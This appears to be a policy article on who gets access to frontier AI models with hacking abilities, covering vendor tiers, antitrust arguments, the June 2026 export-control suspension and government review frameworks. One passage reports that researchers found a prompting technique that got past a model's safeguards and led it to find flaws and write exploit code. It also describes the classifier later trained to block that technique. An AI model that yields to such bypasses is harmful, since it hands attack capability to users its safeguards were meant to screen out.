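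Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of a report that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Anthropic cofounder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*. He also mentioned a shortage of computing capacity, which explains why some customer had to lose capacity but not why Anthropic chose Windsurf. Kaplan didn't present the decision as a safety measure.

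A year later, Anthropic did give a safety reason when it limited Fable's help with AI development, but some of its customers suspected a commercial one. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* reported fears that Anthropic would keep its best technology for its own products. In April, the investor Martin Casado had predicted that only the companies that build the most powerful models would eventually have access to them. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he has an interest in the dispute.

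The same article describes an incident that may explain the distrust. Anthropic invited the design companies Figma and Canva to be partners for a new tool, Claude Design, then added so many features before the launch that it competed with their own products, and Figma withdrew. The incident didn't involve access tiers, but it might reasonably make a security vendor wary of having to describe its product to Anthropic.

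### Telling safety reasons from commercial ones

A restriction can serve both purposes, and the people who set it may not know which mattered more to them. Outsiders can still look for evidence that favors one explanation.

| Restriction | Safety reason | Possible commercial reason | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview for selected partners only | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Too little computing capacity; publicity | Records of Anthropic's spare capacity in April 2026 |
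| No products that let customers prompt Mythos | Nobody has vetted those customers | Protects Anthropic's own sales | How Anthropic treats products whose customers all have its approval |
| Limits on Fable's help with AI development | Slows AI that speeds up its own development | Slows rival developers | Whether Anthropic grants exceptions, and to whom |
| Windsurf's loss of capacity | None given | Reported purchase by OpenAI | Kaplan's statement largely settles it |

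The second row is the easiest to check. Anthropic already lets approved customers use Defense and Red Team Access through other companies' platforms, as long as each customer applies to Anthropic. This suggests that it is mainly concerned about unvetted users. If Anthropic started refusing platforms that compete closely with its own products, the commercial explanation would become more plausible.

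Lee wrote in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that skeptics wondered whether Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because it couldn't serve more users. Anthropic said its reason was purely safety. Its public release of Fable in June gives this some support, because Fable came with filters that address misuse but save little capacity, since most requests still go to the same large model. But Anthropic may also have gained capacity between April and June.

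The cost of a rule to the company that sets it is another useful sign of motive. Anthropic expected its 30-day data retention rule to drive away some business customers, and the rule doesn't hinder competitors, so safety is the more likely motive. A ban on competing products costs Anthropic little and can directly hinder its rivals.

Under Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5, finding a flaw counted as less risky once competing models could find it too, so a rival's release was a safety reason to loosen the filters as well as a commercial one. If Anthropic loosened a restriction the week after OpenAI released a similar model, critics might conclude that it had only ever cared about sales, but the timing would be weaker evidence of this than it seems.

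The best evidence would be decisions on similar applicants. If Anthropic regularly rejected firms that competed with Claude Security but accepted others with the same credentials and security controls, safety would be a poor explanation for the rejections. Outsiders would need application records to test this. A competition authority could demand them in an investigation, along with internal emails about why a rule exists.

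### The case that tiers widen access

The best argument for access tiers is that without them, fewer people would have these models. In April, Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of Mythos. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. If every user had to have the same version, Anthropic would have had to choose between giving everyone the hacking abilities and giving nobody the model.

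Most people lose little under this arrangement. A three-person accounting firm can use the same underlying model as JPMorganChase for nearly everything it does, if it can pay. At launch, Fable cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. So far, Fable is evidence against Casado's prediction, except for customers who build AI themselves.

Whether tiers narrow access depends on what would have happened without them. Madhavi Singh, writing in April on ProMarket, a site published by the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, recalled that OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as too dangerous, and that the large-scale harms it feared did not follow when it released the model. If Anthropic was similarly mistaken about Mythos, tiers should be compared with a full release, and they narrow access. The UK institute's tests only partly settle whether Anthropic was mistaken. Mythos Preview could attack small,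 weakly defended networks by itself once it had access to them, but the simulations had no active defenders, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

Tiers may also make a company slower to loosen its filters. A developer that withholds a model entirely earns nothing from it and so has a strong reason to improve the safeguards, but one that already sells the restricted version to large customers has less to gain by opening it to everyone else. This risk hasn't yet had much visible effect, as Anthropic has reduced Fable's blocks considerably since June and opened Mythos to applications.

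### What competition authorities have done

No competition authority appears to have opened a case about access tiers. The current investigations that Bologa (2026) surveys in *AI Antitrust* concern chips and platforms, including Nvidia's purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

Singh made the most direct legal argument against Glasswing. She argued that the partners' sharing of information and the exclusion of everyone else could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which bans agreements that restrain trade. For example, Google could use Mythos to secure its browser and CrowdStrike also had the model, but smaller browser makers and security firms didn't have access.

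A group boycott requires an agreement to shut others out, but Anthropic seems to have chosen the partners itself, and a company is usually free to choose its customers. The argument about exclusion would be stronger if partners had asked Anthropic to keep their competitors out, but no public evidence suggests that they did. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to applications, which ended much of the exclusivity. Singh proposed that Anthropic ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly issued several of these letters for medical suppliers.

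US officials have commented more on cooperation between AI companies than on how each company treats its customers. In April, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said his team was monitoring information-sharing and collaboration in AI, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss slowing AI development. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an exemption, The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported. He objected that regulation can keep new competitors out, which is also the concern about strict vetting rules.

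Four consumers then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the suit, which does not concern access tiers either.

In a 2014 statement, the two US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. That probably covers Glasswing partners who warn each other about flaws. It doesn't clearly cover a decision about who may use a model, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* advises companies to check whether their cooperation shuts others out. The Biden administration withdrew the agencies' broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and its successor had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety”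 Cartel*.

European officials have talked more about dependence on foreign companies. After the US government cut off foreign users in June, the EU's competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, warned that "technological dependencies can quickly become strategic vulnerabilities", MLex (2026) reported.

The EU has also acted in cases that resemble a dispute over access tiers. The European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp for rival AI assistants while it investigates. It has told Google to give competing assistants equal access to certain Android features, most of them by August 2027, according to Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. In both cases, a company controlled something its rivals needed, and a security vendor could argue that Anthropic does too.

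But WhatsApp and Android are far more entrenched than any single AI model. A vendor that Anthropic rejects can apply to OpenAI or Google, or use an open-weight model. Market power is also hard to measure in this industry. Thomas (2026), in *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models*, examines revenue, tokens, downloads and web traffic, and concludes that authorities have to look directly at the effects on competition where such figures can't cover the whole market. For access tiers, that would mean finding out whether security companies without Mythos or OpenAI's Cyber models have lost customers to those that have them.

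## How governments influence who gets access

A government can test a model before release, receive it early for its own use, advise the company on which users to admit, or forbid access. The US government did all four in 2026.

| Role | Who makes the final decision | US example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The company | The Commerce Department's agreements to test models from several developers |
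| Early use | The company, as with any customer | The National Security Agency's use of Mythos |
| Advice on users | Formally the company | Reviews of applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access |
| Prohibition | The government | The June order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

Testing is the least disputed government role. By June, Anthropic had worked with US agencies on testing for nearly two years. In May, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

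Governments both use frontier models and restrict access to them, and these roles can conflict. The National Security Agency (NSA) had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. When the Commerce Department acted against foreign users in June, parts of the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos 5 too, according to GovConWire, which cited the trade publication Nextgov/FCW.

### The June executive order

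On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials and using a classified process to measure a model's hacking abilities.

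A developer that takes part can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner gets the model, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order had a 90-day access window, and reports suggest that an even earlier draft would have made the review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

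The order could also widen access. It directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access programs tend to miss these kinds of organizations.

The NSA sets the threshold for designating models and also uses the models. Because it may get early access to every model it designates, it has some reason to set the threshold low. The process is classified, so outsiders can't check whether it does.

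### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under export control rules, telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the letter, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

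US export controls can apply inside the country because the law can treat giving technology to a foreigner there as an export. Anthropic therefore had to consider a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed nationality controls.

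Anthropic has given the most detailed account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including a Chinese one, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on writing the exploit code could do it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model.

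If that is right, the suspension kept very little from attackers, who could have used another company's model. But Anthropic had an interest in downplaying the jailbreak. The bypass also surfaced within three days of release, so the government may have worried less about these flaws than about what else people would get out of the model.

In response, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also mistakenly blocks ordinary coding more often. Anthropic says researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

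The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 back to a set of US organizations. An unnamed source in GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use* said the set included more than 100 organizations, many of them Fortune 500 companies. Earlier that month, about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing, Fortune (2026) reported.

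Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline for a few more days. This order makes sense if the government cared more about who the users were than about the safeguards. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still working with the government then to restore Mythos 5 to the rest of its Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

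Anthropic also announced that it will give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with them, report serious jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government research. Some of these commitments continue existing work, and it isn't clear whether the government required any of them in return for lifting the controls. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit.

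### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. Two unnamed people told The Information that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff the model would go to a small group of partners first because the government had asked for this. On June 26, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request and said it had told the government who was taking part. It added that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users.

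Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of partners. Officials have much less control if they are only told who the partners are than if they approve each one. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* said Altman reportedly told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, and it found no public criteria for eligibility. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) put the number of partners at about 20 and reported that OpenAI hadn't expected such severe limits.

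The preview was short. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI.

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, unlike Anthropic's compliance with the June 12 letter. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, rejects this distinction, arguing that the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier acted as a threat to every other developer. The timing supports that view, but OpenAI said it saw a preview as the fastest path to a full release, an explanation equally consistent with a threat and with ordinary bargaining.

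### Gold Eagle

In July, the administration launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that Trump had ordered in June. It collects industry reports of flaws, ranks them and coordinates the repairs, so that several organizations don't scan the same software while other programs go unchecked. The White House (2026) announcement describes no role for it in deciding who can use a model.

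CNBC reported a much larger government role that same week. Two people familiar with the matter said that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak. One source said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Quartz (2026) gave a similar account but relied on the same CNBC report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

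| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's own statement |
| OpenAI told the government who the partners were | OpenAI's own statement |
| Two White House offices, for cybersecurity and for science, made the request | One unnamed source |
| The government approved each GPT-5.6 customer | Press reports; OpenAI's launch post mentions only sharing the names |
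| Gold Eagle coordinates the repair of software flaws | The executive order and the White House announcement |
| Gold Eagle approves partner lists | Unnamed sources; a White House official denied that the government gives approvals |

The third claim comes from Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called the request the first of its kind before a release.

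The executive order may explain the conflicting accounts of Gold Eagle. One section creates the clearinghouse, and another creates the joint selection of trusted partners. CNBC's sources may have used the name Gold Eagle for both. If so, they could be right about the government's influence over access but have named the wrong program.

Later events suggest that not every user needs government approval. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days, and its help pages mention government review only for Specialized Access. But these applicants want models that Anthropic has already released, and the government could have more say over who previews an unreleased one.

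### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies attended a White House meeting about the framework and agreed to it. The government didn't plan to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on September 10.

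The US government has kept its framework for reviewing AI models private, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Developers would submit nearly finished models for review. During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, and the company's own employees would have limited access to them.

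Open-weight models seem to be outside the framework. This spares their developers a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exclusion also covers the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and the right wants the framework's text published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

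A smaller developer can't tell from public documents whether its next model would need a review or how a customer becomes a trusted partner.

### The government's part in Specialized Access

The clearest documented case of government advice on users is Specialized Access, where Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Anthropic's help page doesn't name the agency involved or explain what the agency checks and whether it can veto an applicant. The government might only compare names with intelligence records, or it might in practice decide who gets access. Applicants should ask which agencies will see their applications, since they have to describe the critical systems they test.

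This matters most for foreign applicants. A European grid operator may be comfortable telling Anthropic where it needs to look for weaknesses, but not telling the US government. Its national authorities may also have rules about sharing such information.

Anthropic can't normally find out whether a foreign intelligence service secretly controls a business, but a government agency with access to intelligence might know.

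The Glasswing partners Anthropic moved to this level didn't need a new review for the models they already used. New applicants face a harder process than the firms Anthropic chose in the spring.

In October, Anthropic also published reasons it might turn an organization down at any access level. It considers the laws where the organization operates and the risks that someone could divert the model's abilities or that a government could compel access. It is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to make more organizations eligible, in the US and abroad. This suggests the government influences which countries' organizations can qualify, as well as decisions about individual organizations.

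### How allies got access

The UK was the only foreign government known to have early access to Mythos Preview, through its AI Security Institute, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

The EU had to negotiate over access for months. In late May, Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* reported that the European Commission confirmed on June 1 that it had held several productive meetings with the company. People familiar with the talks said one open question was how much of European systems Anthropic could see while ENISA used the model. The US government then cut off access for foreign users.

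On September 10, the Commission announced that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't get, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). An unnamed source said the UK institute hadn't received the new version either. Anthropic declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether the company or the US government had held it back. If the UK institute did miss 5.1, the gap was short, because it tested the model behind version 5.2 before its release in November.

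The EU had alternatives while it negotiated access to Claude Mythos 5. The Commission said in early July that it could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and by September ENISA was also testing GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Having two suppliers makes a government less dependent on one company's decision, but the EU is still exposed to decisions by the US government because both suppliers are American.

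These cases involve delays and partial access for public agencies, not outright refusals. A deal that gives ENISA access to the model doesn't extend to European banks or hospitals, although ENISA could warn them about flaws it finds.

The EU's legal powers would have helped little in the spring because the Commission's AI Office began enforcement only in August 2026. Until then, the EU could do little but ask. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the office demand documents and evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts, and Article 93 lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. RUSI notes that companies are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, which may be one reason the talks concerned ENISA instead.

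More importantly, these powers only cover inspecting a model or keeping it off the market. They don't allow ENISA to use Mythos to search European software for flaws, and they don't require Anthropic to accept a European applicant. If a US order stopped Anthropic from serving Europe, the Commission could punish the company, but forcing the model off the European market would leave European defenders with even less access.

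Other allies want a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be part of the process, so that they apply similar standards instead of having "something that gets imposed".

Other governments could instead depend less on American companies. RUSI expects the June cutoff to strengthen efforts to build national models, and a group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced plans for one. RUSI also expects more countries to rely on open-weight models, as Singapore's national program already does with the Chinese model Qwen. If many do, US restrictions will offer less protection, because the US government cannot cut off access to those models.

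### Who should decide

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what someone denied access to a tier can do about it. It doesn't object to tiers as such.

Companies can claim more technical knowledge than governments. In June, for example, Anthropic could test whether other models reproduced the reported behavior. But a company earns money from the customers it approves and may compete with applicants, so its judgment isn't neutral.

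Governments have a stronger claim to authority over national security than AI companies do, and voters can remove them. They can also weigh harms to people who aren't any company's customers. But the US government's choices in 2026 show why critics want limits on that authority. The June 12 letter sorted users by nationality rather than by conduct. The first organizations to regain access to Mythos 5 were American, so an honest Canadian security team had to wait while US companies could resume work.

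A government may also be in a dispute with the company whose model it is judging. When the executive order appeared, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was suing to overturn the label. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the clause on trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which the administration secretly gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but an unpublished framework would make it hard for outsiders to find out.

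Critics with different politics share this complaint. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view and has cosponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, to set this up. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to define that power and add mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

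Anthropic asked for something similar after the suspension, calling for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers and for a "durable, transparent process". A large company can benefit from rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet, so its support isn't purely a matter of principle. Even so, common rules would reduce a danger that RUSI points out. Each company now negotiates with the government alone, and one already in trouble has little power to refuse.

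The government has good reason to keep its hacking tests secret. If it published them, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and the tests might reveal real weaknesses. But it could publish its criteria for trusted partners while keeping its intelligence on individual applicants secret. Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from penetration testers without obvious harm.

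### Notice, reasons and appeal

A rejected applicant needs to know that someone has made a decision, why, and where to challenge it. The table shows what public documents and press accounts establish under each arrangement, as of early December 2026.

| Arrangement | Notice | Reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense and Red Team Access | Email | General factors published; no promise of individual reasons | New application after seven days |
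| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Email, with no target time | The same; not established whether applicants learn of a government objection | New application after seven days; no stated route to the government reviewers |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue for individuals | Result of the ID check | Support staff can't give details of the checks | Possibly another attempt |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 preview | No open application | No published criteria | None established |
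| Trusted partners under the executive order | Not established | Not established | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |
| Export control directive | Letter to Anthropic; users heard from the company | National security | Negotiation by the company; lawsuits |

Anthropic's published criteria give applicants the most guidance, but Anthropic itself reviews any new application. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, and its help page describes no independent appeal.

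The executive order's clause denying enforceable rights doesn't rule out a lawsuit under another law. A firm denied access would have more trouble finding a decision to challenge. If officials only advise an AI company to deny the firm access, they can say the company is free to choose its customers, the company can cite national security, and the firm may never learn which of them objected.

When a government issues a formal prohibition, people at least know who issued it and when. This one affected far more people than any rejected application, but Anthropic could dispute it, and Legion, the legal startup with Canadian staff, could sue. Their chances in court may still be poor, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the law that normally lets courts review agency actions. A constitutional challenge remains possible.

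The EU's powers are easier to contest because the AI Act is a published law that sets out what the AI Office can demand from developers. Those powers don't help applicants who are refused access, since the Act gives nobody a right to use a model.

Anthropic could fix part of this without new legislation by telling rejected Specialized Access applicants whether it turned them down itself or the government objected. A firm rejected for weak evidence could then prepare a better application, and one the government had blocked would know to contact a lawyer or its member of Congress.
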